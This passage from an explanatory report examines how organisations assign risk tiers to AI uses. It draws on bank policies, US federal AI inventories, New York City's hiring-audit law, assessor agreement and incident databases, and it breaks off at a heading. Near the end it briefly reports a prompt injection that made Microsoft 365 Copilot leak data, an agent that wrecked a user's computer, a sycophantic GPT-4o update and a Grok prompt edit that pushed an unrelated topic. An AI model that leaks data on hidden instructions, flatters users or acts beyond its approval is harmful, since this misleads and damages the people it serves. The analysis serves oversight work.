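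Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) describes a short screening that identifies AI systems in need of "enhanced oversight". The bank, which serves about 16 million customers in Australia, requires specialists and senior leaders to review those systems before development starts. Rejecting a system at that stage wastes much less work than rejecting it after months of development, but the reviewers have to judge a plan without test results.

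The bank also rates the risk of the underlying model. Someone independent of the developer reviews every model before launch, but the form of the review depends on the rating, and models with some ratings need approval from a technical committee. A separate AI Risk Committee advises on the higher-risk uses. The bank's account of this process doesn't include the questions or cut-offs it uses, so an outsider can't work out how it would classify the refund agent. The account also leaves out employees' own use of AI and the assistants they build for internal use, which might include a meeting summariser.

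DBS, a bank based in Singapore, assesses how material each model is and keeps a central register, according to its *Responsible and Ethical AI in Banking and Finance*. The bank's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, is used only by staff but still has human oversight, strict data controls and a gradual rollout, according to Singapore Law Watch's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*.

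### When the provider requires human review

A provider's terms can require a check that the deployer's own scheme doesn't. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, education, housing, credit, insurance, law and medicine. Anthropic's September 2025 policy required a qualified professional to review certain advice and decisions in a similar list of areas, but only in products that consumers use directly.

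If the retailer built its applicant ranker on an OpenAI model under those terms, a recruiter would have to review the decisions even if the retailer had rated the ranker as moderate. The deployer should therefore treat the provider's requirements as a minimum. But a provider rarely sees how a recruiter uses a ranked list, so it will struggle to tell whether the recruiter reviewed the decisions properly or just clicked "approve".

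Microsoft also distinguishes between sensitive and unsupported uses. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* defines an unsupported use as one for which the company did not design or evaluate the system, or that it advises customers to avoid. This distinction could be useful in a deployer's questionnaire. If the provider never tested a tool for hiring, its published test results are little evidence of how well the tool ranks applicants, and the retailer would have to test that itself.

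### When a use case needs a new tier

A tier goes out of date when the answers it was based on change. Besides the changes to data, tools, audience and model mentioned earlier, Stanford requires reclassification when a rewrite of the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) changes what the system can do. Other triggers include a move into another country's jurisdiction, a new purpose, and any change that brings a previously exempt system within the rules.

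The last of these matters because an exempt system isn't in the inventory and nobody is responsible for monitoring it. Suppose the retailer exempts a tool that summarises public product reviews, and an employee later connects it to customers' private complaints. The tool now needs to be classified for the first time, but nobody will be reminded to do it because the tool isn't in the inventory.

A use case's risk tier can rise gradually as the AI is given new tools. ARC's guide to coding assistants describes four stages. An assistant that only suggests code should be low-risk, and one that edits files with approval should be medium-risk. One that works alone for half an hour or more, and may skip approvals, is medium- or high-risk, and one with access to live systems is high-risk. A year of supplier updates could move the retailer's code-completion tool through several of these stages, though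 each update might seem too minor to report.

Commonwealth Bank may require a new independent review when someone updates a model, depending on the type and significance of the change. This avoids a full review for every small correction, but someone has to judge which changes are significant. The developer who made the change knows it best, but also has the most reason to call it minor, because a review would delay their work.

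Reclassifying a system may not reveal added risk if the system is already in the top tier. If the retailer raises the refund agent's limit from $200 to $5,000 per payment, the agent stays high-risk in ARC because no higher tier exists. The retailer should still review the change, since the largest possible loss from a mistaken payment is now 25 times as large.

A new model creates a similar problem. None of ARC's twelve scores depends on how accurate or reliable the model is. If the supplier replaces the model behind the applicant ranker, an assessor who repeats the questionnaire will probably give the same answers and get the same tier, even if the new model is much worse at judging applications. The retailer has to repeat its pre-launch tests to find out whether performance has dropped. Gradual changes are even harder to catch because nobody announces them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge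 that ARC provides a snapshot and may not capture such drift.

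## How reliable are the classifications in practice?

Companies rarely publish the risk tiers they give their AI uses, so outsiders can't check them. US federal agencies have to publish theirs, and any use they label high-impact must pass extra checks. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies kept most of their high-risk labels. When they did make a change, they removed the label four times as often as they added it.

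### The federal test for high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually known as M-25-21, set the current rules. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run.

The rules effectively create two tiers. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include people's rights and privacy, their access to jobs, credit or government services, and their health and safety. An output can be one of several principal bases, and a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees every decision.

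Vought also lists 15 categories in which agencies must presume that AI is high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. But the presumption covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action", so the rule is partly circular. An official who thinks a tool is not a principal basis for a decision or action could conclude that the presumption does not apply to it.

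For a high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before launch and monitor it afterwards;
- write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews;
- train the operators and provide suitable human oversight;
- offer the people affected a human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
- take feedback from users and the public.

An agency can avoid some or all of this in three ways.

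| Route | Who decides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Determination | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the agency's chief AI officer in writing | The use is in a presumed category but doesn't meet the definition |
| Waiver | The chief AI officer, who can't delegate the decision | A required check would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations |
| Pilot | The chief AI officer, who certifies the pilot | The trial is small and short, people can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the checks where practicable |

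Agencies must publish a summary of each determination and waiver, with the reason for it, as far as the law allows. The chief AI officer must renew each waiver every year and can overturn a determination at any time.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to put the checks in place. After that, an agency had to stop using any high-impact AI that didn't comply. Removing the high-impact label therefore spared an agency both the checks and the risk of having to switch the system off. As with the exemption in Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act, the party that first classifies the system is the one that would have to meet the extra requirements of a higher classification.

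### What agencies reported for 2025

Every agency outside the Defense Department and the intelligence services must publish an inventory of its AI uses each year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report 20 common kinds of use collectively. These include summarising meetings, generating code and searching the agency's own information, three categories that describe three of the online retailer's five uses fairly well. A high-impact use still needs its own entry, but someone must first notice that a particular search tool, for example, is high-impact.

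*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register rebuilt from OMB's data file in August 2026, lists 3,611 uses from 41 agencies. Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact. They presumed another 110 were high-impact but determined that they were not, so they exempted about one in five of the 555 uses in these two groups. *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, from the news site FedScoop, also gives the figure of 110.

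The share of high-impact uses varies enormously between agencies.

| Agency | Uses reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Agencies do different work, so the share of AI uses they select for extra safety checks should differ. NASA told FedScoop that most of its systems are still in research, partly because the safety standards for human spaceflight are strict. Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system, while Health and Human Services (HHS) mostly funds, regulates and researches healthcare. But *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, counted 89 HHS uses that support health or medical services.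 It would be surprising if almost none of them significantly affected anyone's health or access to care.

FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that none of the four uses HHS put in the stricter category in 2024 had a high-impact label in 2025. One of them extracts details about parents from the notices that border officials send when they separate a child from its family. HHS presumed that this use was high-impact but determined that it was not, because the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and its output is not a principal basis for a decision. That describes the tool's task reasonably well, but its errors could still matter a great deal, because staff may be slower to follow up on a case if the tool misses a parent's name.

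A second HHS tool processed reports about the safety of children who had left the agency's care. In 2024, HHS wrote that the tool would also recommend which reports to deal with first. A very similar entry in 2025, under a new title, leaves out the recommendations. The 2025 entry's lower rating is easy to defend if HHS removed that function, but if HHS only changed the description, a child whose report the tool ranks low could still wait just as long.

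HHS also planned to have generative AI make "the first cut at scoring" essays for nursing scholarships. In 2024 it labelled this use as affecting rights or safety, but in 2025 it didn't even list it as presumed high-impact. An applicant whose essay is eliminated at that stage might reasonably consider the score a principal basis for the result.

### How many labels changed

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses that appeared under the same agency and name in both 2024 and 2025. Of the 207 that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 were labelled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. For more than half of those 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses, including some in healthcare billing and diagnosis, gained the high-impact label for the first time.

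The 32 downgrades include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help the FBI's field offices decide which threats to look into first. This sorting determines which threats an agent sees soon, though it may not decide any case.

Matching by name probably misses some changes. Of the 351 uses agencies had flagged in 2024, 144 have no match in the comparison. Agencies may have retired some and renamed others. HHS's tool for child safety reports, for example, had a new title as well as a lower rating.

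It is also unclear how much the test changed. Brookings describes the earlier labels as covering AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is broader than a principal basis. A narrower test would explain some downgrades. However, FedScoop reports that the definitions under both presidents depended on whether the output was "a principal basis". If so, the new wording explains fewer of the 32 downgrades.

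Even a correct label doesn't show that an agency did the checks. OMB required agencies to answer nine questions about risk management for each fully deployed high-impact use. Brookings found that more than 85% of those uses lacked some of the required information. GAO, Congress's auditor, had earlier recommended that 15 agencies complete and correct their inventories.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* lists an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses, and agencies left the question blank for 317. But many of the 445 were still in development or on trial, and agencies didn't have to answer for those. Agencies may also have appeal processes they didn't report, and the inventory doesn't show whether the reported ones work.

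### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done by early April. Veterans Affairs, which has by far the most high-impact uses, answered all nine questions for the 90 of them it had deployed. Brookings' 85% figure may predate those answers.

Other agencies changed their labels. The Energy Department reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact. They were Copilot for Microsoft 365, a general office assistant, and Copilot Studio, which people use to build their own assistants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with an AI system for managing records. One version of EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) is dated April 7, four days after the deadline. The one deployed use that EPA still rated high-impact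 had not met all the requirements.

These changes also make the government-wide total of 445 high-impact uses less certain. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* still counts two at EPA, so the total may include some uses that agencies have since downgraded.

An agency can also avoid the deadline by changing a system's listed stage of development. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses from "deployed" to "pre-deployment" or "retired". If staff stopped using those systems, the department did what the rules require. But the listed stage isn't always reliable. FedScoop found that HHS listed an identity-checking tool as pre-deployment even though, according to the same entry, a contractor had been using it since 2024.

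Few agencies used waivers. The Energy Department waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it also rated the tool not high-impact. Only high-impact uses need waivers, so whoever completed the entry may have misunderstood the rules.

The Labor Department published no risk levels before the deadline. It later rated only one use as high-impact, a tool that removes personal information from documents. This looks strict compared with HHS's decision to exempt the tool for separated families, since both tools mainly pick out details in a text. But the rule is loose enough to support both decisions. Labor could argue that a name its tool misses may become public at once, whereas an HHS employee can still correct the other tool's mistakes.

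Homeland Security, Justice and HHS had not posted updated inventories when FedScoop published its account. Homeland Security had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to confirm people's identities by photographing them and checking the photos against a database.

### Correction or avoidance?

Some of the removed labels were probably too cautious. Most people use an office assistant to draft emails and summarise documents, and few schemes would put that in the top tier. If Oak Ridge had kept the label, its staff would have had to write an impact assessment and consider appeals for a tool that normally makes no decisions about people. An assistant that an employee built in Copilot Studio to screen job applicants would still need its own entry.

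The overall numbers also fit the view that agencies were mostly correcting mistakes, since an agency determined to avoid the checks could have removed far more labels. Agencies kept 85% of the matched labels, and the number of flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, although the inventory grew so much that their share fell from 16.5% to 12.3%.

On the other hand, 32 uses lost the label and only eight gained it. Honest correction could produce some imbalance, since agencies that had been too cautious would have more labels to remove than to add. But agencies correcting honestly should also find some risky uses they had missed, which the presumed categories make easier to spot.

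The timing is consistent with either view. Energy and EPA removed labels just when keeping them began to require more work, as an agency avoiding work would. But a conscientious agency would also have checked its labels most carefully then, because a wrong label now mattered more.

The written reasons are too short to show whether an exemption is justified. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, told FedScoop that the justification for an exemption could be only two sentences long. He questioned whether agencies were reading the definition faithfully or opportunistically. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what staff do with the AI's output, such as whether they open the original documents and how often they reach a different conclusion from the AI.

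The test itself is part of the difficulty. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is often hard to tell whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be much easier to decide whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. People would probably agree more often on that question, but many more uses would then need the full checks, including tools that only fetch the right form.

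Nobody has independently classified the same uses, so the data can't show how often agencies are wrong. The largest source of uncertainty is the 3,166 entries without a high-impact label. If 2% of them deserved it, agencies would have missed about 63 high-impact uses. Some of these entries have no rating at all. The General Services Administration, for example, didn't sort its uses by risk. The inventory also excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence services, and Brookings notes that it doesn't account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort.

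### When hiring tools count as high-impact

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management explained how it would apply the test to hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), by the office's director, Scott Kupor, urges agencies to use more AI and warns that they may be losing efficiency and quality by not adopting it. The office advises agencies but leaves each classification to them.

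In Kupor's view, an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. The exemption applies because the justification for the decision comes from the official's own review, so human oversight alone isn't enough.

Kupor applies this even to AI that scores or ranks candidates, a use presumed to be high-impact. Such a tool is typically not high-impact if an official can trace every score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and would reach the same result from the original documents. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without checking the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

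This is a sensible test because it depends on what people do, not on who signed the form. But it's hard to apply before launch, when nobody has reviewed anything yet. Suppose a federal agency used the retailer's applicant ranker to score 450 applications. At five minutes each, an official would need 37.5 hours to read them all. An official who did this would have a good case that the ranker isn't high-impact, but the ranker would have saved little time. If the official read only the top 50, the use should count as high-impact by Kupor's reasoning.

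Kupor suggests a middle course, at least for tools that check applicants' eligibility, in which agencies test samples of the output for accuracy, especially decisions that would remove someone from consideration. Sampling would show how often the AI makes mistakes, but it isn't an independent review of each applicant. An agency that relied on it would have evidence of the ranker's accuracy but only a weak argument that the ranker isn't a principal basis for its decisions.

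Another problem with the test is that a use can lose its high-impact label because of a safeguard. An agency that promises careful human review then no longer has to meet M-25-21's requirements to train the reviewers and monitor the system, though these would help to show whether the review is careful. Kupor reduces this risk by retaining some duties whatever the label, such as keeping each hiring action open to audit and giving rejected applicants a way to ask for reconsideration. Kupor also offers agencies model wording for a determination, which commits them to revisit it if an audit finds that the review isn't working as described.

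The model wording might improve on two-sentence justifications, because it has a space for the specific facts of the workflow. But an official could fill that space with a description of how the review is supposed to work. A more convincing determination would include evidence from a trial, such as how many planted errors the reviewers caught.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried a similar test on private employers. In July 2023, it began enforcing Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, as Mayuga (2025), then head of the agency that enforces the law, told the city council. Employers must also publish information about the audit.

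The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the retailer's recruiters give the ranker's score 40% of the weight, and work experience and an interview 30% each, the law applies. If they change the weights to 32%, 34% and 34%, it no longer applies, even though the software makes the same mistakes.

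*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how employers used this freedom. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and some may have sent the notice by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't submit applications. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tool. The study's title refers to this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

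The researchers also wrote to employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. With so few replies, the proportion means little. The employers may well have been right, but neither applicants nor researchers could check.

The published audits may also be unusually favourable. They compare the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that doesn't like its result has a strong incentive to conclude that the law does not apply.

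The study covers only the law's first few months, and its sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates. Later evidence suggests the city did little to check employers' decisions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller found in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", with poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

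That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the city agency, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff. The law firm's warning covers the agency's work in general, so it isn't evidence that more employers now publish their audits.

### Do assessors agree with each other?

Two honest assessors could also classify the same use differently. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

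kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. If two assessors each picked 12 of 100 uses as high-impact at random, they would give the same label to about 79 uses, mostly because both would call most uses low-impact.

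For *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 2,285 AI incidents from the news by the EU AI Act's four levels of risk, the type of harm, and the cause. Two experts labelled each incident and a third settled their disagreements. The kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.74. Researchers generally consider that substantial agreement.

In the example with 100 uses, a kappa of 0.74 would mean that the assessors gave the same label to about 95. But they would agree on only about nine of the 12 uses each labelled high-impact. Each assessor would send about three uses for extra checks that the other would not.

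Agreement on risk tiers alone might be lower. The 0.74 covers all the labels together, and some are much easier than others, such as whether the harm happened before or after the system's release. A language model had also suggested labels before the experts began, which probably made them agree more often than if they had started from a blank form.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how well language models could reproduce the final labels. The models identified the timing correctly in 91–94% of cases but matched the risk level in only 50–54%. Training two models on the experts' labels made little difference to their accuracy on risk level. One improved from 51% to 54%, and the other fell from 53% to 51%.

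One possible reason is that the risk level under the EU's law depends on what a system is for, and a news story about an accident may not explain that. The experts may also have been inconsistent, in which case no model could match them very closely. Zhang and colleagues used the model with 54% accuracy to label all 54,386 incidents in their collection, so the collection's overall breakdown by risk level is unreliable. Newer models may do better, but a deployer shouldn't let software assign risk tiers without first testing it on uses that people have classified carefully.

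RiskNet is also an imperfect guide to intake reviews, because its experts knew what had gone wrong. Someone who classifies a refund agent before launch has to imagine what could go wrong, which probably leaves more room for disagreement.

The federal labels give a rough measure of consistency over time. If Brookings matched exactly 1,000 uses, the kappa between the 2024 and 2025 labels would be about 0.87. That is higher than the agreement between RiskNet's experts, but it measures agreement between years rather than between people. An official who copies last year's label into this year's inventory produces perfect consistency even if the label is wrong.

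A better test would have several assessors separately assign tiers to the same descriptions of planned uses. The test could also tell half of them how much work each tier involves. If that half chose lower tiers, the difference would measure how much the workload influences the classification, which the federal inventory can't reveal. A company could run a small version with 50 of its own uses and two people from different departments. The uses they disagreed on would show which questions in its form need clearer wording.

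## Do risk tiers miss the harms that actually occur?

Risk tiers miss some of the harms that occur, but nobody knows what share. Several well-documented failures involved office tools that most schemes would put in a low or middle tier. To find out whether these are exceptions, a researcher would need figures that organisations almost never publish.

Most risk tiers are based on judgements about what could go wrong rather than counts of actual incidents. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act's risk levels as the result of an abstract assessment by the EU's lawmakers and the European Commission. *CORTEX* (2025) instead builds its risk scores from the types of incident that appear most often in a public database. These scores reflect real events, but only those that someone noticed and reported.

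### What a proper test needs

A proper test of tiering needs:

- the tier each use case had before the harm, because someone who already knows what went wrong will tend to rate the use as risky;
- the number of use cases in each tier;
- a record of harms that doesn't depend on press coverage.

Most harms can come from low-tier uses even when the tiers are accurate, so judging the tiers requires knowing how many uses each one contains. Suppose a company has 1,000 uses of AI, and in one year 4 in the top tier and 18 in lower tiers cause harm. If the top tier contains 100 uses, 4% of them caused harm, compared with 2% of the other 900. The company correctly identified the riskier uses, even though 82% of the harms came from lower tiers. If the top tier contains 500 uses, the rates are 0.8% and 3.6%, so the company has been giving extra checks to the less risky half.

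No published study appears to have all three. The US federal inventory comes fairly close because it lists thousands of uses with their labels, but it isn't a record of harms.

Even a complete list of harms wouldn't show whether a stricter check would have prevented them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators also need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system, and information about the tools it used. Public databases usually lack these details because companies contribute voluntarily and the information can be sensitive. If the online retailer's refund agent pays a false claim, the complaint might have contained hidden instructions, or the agent might have misread the refund policy. A filter for prompt injection would help only against hidden instructions, and a newspaper report is unlikely to identify the cause.

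### What companies tell investors

The closest thing to a test compares AI incidents with the risks companies had disclosed to investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Their filings are public and dated, so anyone can see what a company had disclosed before an incident.

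In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and identified the companies that provided or deployed each system. For 1,901 of the incidents, at least one of those companies had filed reports with the SEC both before and after the incident. A language model assigned each incident one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and labelled the relevant passages in the filings using the same types. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a person's (kappa = 0.92).

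An incident's risk counted as disclosed beforehand if the company's latest annual filing, or a quarterly filing since then, mentioned that type of risk.

| When the company disclosed the risk type | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Half of the incidents were of a type that the company disclosed neither before nor afterwards. In 55% of incidents, the company hadn't disclosed the risk type beforehand. This second figure is more relevant to a comparison with risk tiers, because a tier can only help if someone assigns it before the harm.

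Coverage varied widely by kind of harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures (errors, breakdowns and attacks on the system) but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to independent news outlets, and the concentration of power. The figures fall to 62% and 1% if only earlier disclosures count.

A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance, so Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year and repeated the comparison. In the shuffled data, 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society matched. Companies were only somewhat better than chance at naming system failures in advance, and far worse than chance at naming harms to society.

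Companies that only deployed a system had disclosed the risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for those that only provided it. This is discouraging for risk tiering because deployers assign the tiers. But Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may cover AI under general warnings about defective products, which wouldn't count as disclosures in the study.

Filings now match a larger share of incidents. The share with no matching disclosure before or after the incident fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. However, the number of unmatched incidents stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter, while the number with a matching disclosure rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70. Companies now list more types of risk, and a longer list matches more incidents. A company could match every incident by listing all 24 types, just as it could avoid underrating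 any use by putting every use in the top tier, but neither would help it decide where to focus its reviewers' time.

### Why filings are only a proxy for tiers

Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk in its filings before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to a company of that size. Because filings cover what matters to investors and an intake review considers who could get hurt, Amazon's staff could still have rated a system as high-risk and checked it carefully when the filings didn't mention the risk.

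Filings are also much less specific than tiers. A risk tier applies to one use case, but almost half of the valid matches rest on a sentence about the company's AI in general. Such a sentence doesn't show that anyone reviewed the system that failed. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Google's owner, Alphabet.

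The difference between system failures and harms to society is still informative. A person who suffers discrimination or a privacy violation can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, which turns the harm into a cost for the company. No particular person can do that when a search engine change cuts traffic to independent news outlets. A company that designs its own questionnaire may therefore overlook such harms. ARC's questions, for example, largely leave out how much a decision matters to the person it concerns.

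Developers also overlook some risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared incidents with the risks described in model cards, which developers publish to document their models. According to Allmendinger and colleagues' summary, it found that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation. A deployer that copied its list of risks from a model card would probably overlook them too.

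### What incident databases record

RiskNet, described in the previous section, collects AI incidents from the news, so it gives a broad view of the harms that reach the press. Zhang and colleagues list its most frequent types of incident.

| Type of harm | Share |
|---|---|
| AI that isn't capable or robust enough | 19.8% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 18.2% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 11.8% |
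| False or misleading information | 11.1% |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 9.1% |
| Loss of privacy | 5.9% |

Cyberattacks and fraud account for about 30% of the total. Many of these cases involve people who deliberately use AI to harm others and would not submit their plans for intake review, so such cases are weak evidence against risk tiers. Allmendinger and colleagues found something similar in their own data, where malicious use made up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of those they could match to a company's filings.

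The largest category, tools that aren't good enough for their job, is more relevant because such tools can cause harm in any tier. ARC's scores, for example, don't account for accuracy.

RiskNet's shares are rough. The model that assigned the types scored 0.58 out of 1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and wrong labels. The software that groups news reports into incidents also tends to split one event into several, and it found 476 incidents in a test with 351 known ones. About two-thirds of the reports come from one commercial archive of Chinese news, so the mix of types may reflect that archive's coverage as much as the harms AI causes.

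Every database that relies on the press has some bias of this kind. According to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, these databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, point out that two of the main databases define an incident as a single event, which leaves out harm that builds up over time.

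These biases can hide harm in high-tier uses as well as low-tier ones. If the applicant ranker pushes hundreds of good candidates down the list, the harm isn't a single event, and no candidate knows enough to call a journalist. A chatbot that insults one customer does less harm, but it may be in the news the same day. Of the two, probably only the chatbot would appear in a database.

Incident counts also depend on how many people use a system and how often anyone reports a problem, not just on how dangerous the system is. Mengesha and colleagues separated these factors for US chatbot conversations in which people sought support about suicide or self-harm. Matching incidents in one database rose sixfold, from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Over the same period, they estimate that the number of such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and that the number in which the chatbot responded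 badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore grew, but the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%.

That estimate applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, and Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability that use grew while each conversation became safer. Still, it shows that a raw count can mislead. If the retailer's meeting summariser causes more recorded harm than its applicant ranker, that may be only because employees use it a thousand times as often.

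Mandatory reporting won't fill the gap soon. The EU's rules cover serious incidents with high-risk systems and with the most powerful general-purpose models, and the reports go to authorities that don't have to publish them. California's law and New York's, which starts in 2027, apply to only a few leading developers. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents. None of these laws would normally cover an office tool in a low tier.

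### Six incidents in three schemes

Another approach is to take publicly documented incidents and estimate what tier a published scheme would have given the AI use beforehand. The next table does this for six incidents from 2024 to 2026, using the Google Cloud, Stanford and ARC schemes. The tiers are estimates because the organisations involved haven't published their own ratings, and hindsight may have made some of them too high.

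| Incident | Google Cloud | Stanford | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references in Deloitte's report for the Australian government (2025) | Moderate | Moderate | Medium |
| Security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant (2025) | Moderate | Low or moderate | Medium, or high if it can read regulated data |
| Agent that made a user's computer unusable (2024) | Critical | High | High |
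| Update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o too agreeable (2025), for a company that used it as an office assistant | Moderate | Low or moderate | Medium |
| New instructions that sent the public chatbot Grok off topic (2025) | Higher risk, because it serves the public | Moderate | Probably high, because a failure affects many people |
| Hijacked AI tool in the theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange (2026) | Moderate or critical | Moderate or high | Medium or high |

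These incidents show different ways in which tiers can fail, but not how often they fail, because the incidents are not a random sample. An organisation may not register a use or may rate it too low, or the use may change after it is rated. Even when the rating is right, the checks may miss the problem.

### Never registered

Ezell and colleagues describe a user who gave an agent remote access to a computer. The agent made changes to the system that the user hadn't intended and left the machine unusable. All three schemes would put such an agent in the top tier, because it changes live software without approval and the damage is hard to undo. Requiring a person to approve each change would probably have prevented the harm.

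But this was one user's own experiment, and no tiering scheme applied to it. An employee who built a similar assistant in an afternoon might not think of it as a system that needs a form, so better questions on the form would make no difference.

### Rated too low

In 2025, security researchers found that an email containing malicious instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a user's sensitive information without the user noticing. The researchers were testing the product, so Ezell and colleagues describe a vulnerability rather than a theft.

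Someone who rates Copilot by its task, drafting and summarising, would choose a low or middle tier. The US Energy Department removed Copilot's high-impact label in 2026, for understandable reasons. But the flaw depended on what Copilot could read, which included both private files and messages from strangers. Kaganovich and Chuvakin's advice to treat an agent as a highly privileged account fits this danger much better than their moderate rating for employee tools.

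The main check in Google Cloud's middle tier is human approval of the output, which wouldn't have helped because the user saw nothing unusual. A filter on incoming text might have caught the prompt injection, but guard models can miss many of them, as the earlier test of Llama Guard 3 showed.

### Changed after rating

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became excessively flattering and agreeable. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

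A company's GPT-4o office assistant had the same purpose, data and users after the update, so reclassifying it would have produced the same tier. Repeating the pre-launch tests could have caught the problem, but only if the company noticed the update, which didn't change the model's name, and the tests included something like a bad business plan that the model should criticise.

In May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

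This edit changed what Grok said but gave it no new abilities, so it might not have required reclassification under Stanford's rules. A guard model that screens for insults or dangerous instructions might also have let the replies through, because their main problem was that they raised a subject nobody had asked about. Requiring a second person to approve every change to the prompt would have taken fewer resources and probably worked better.

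### Rated correctly but not caught

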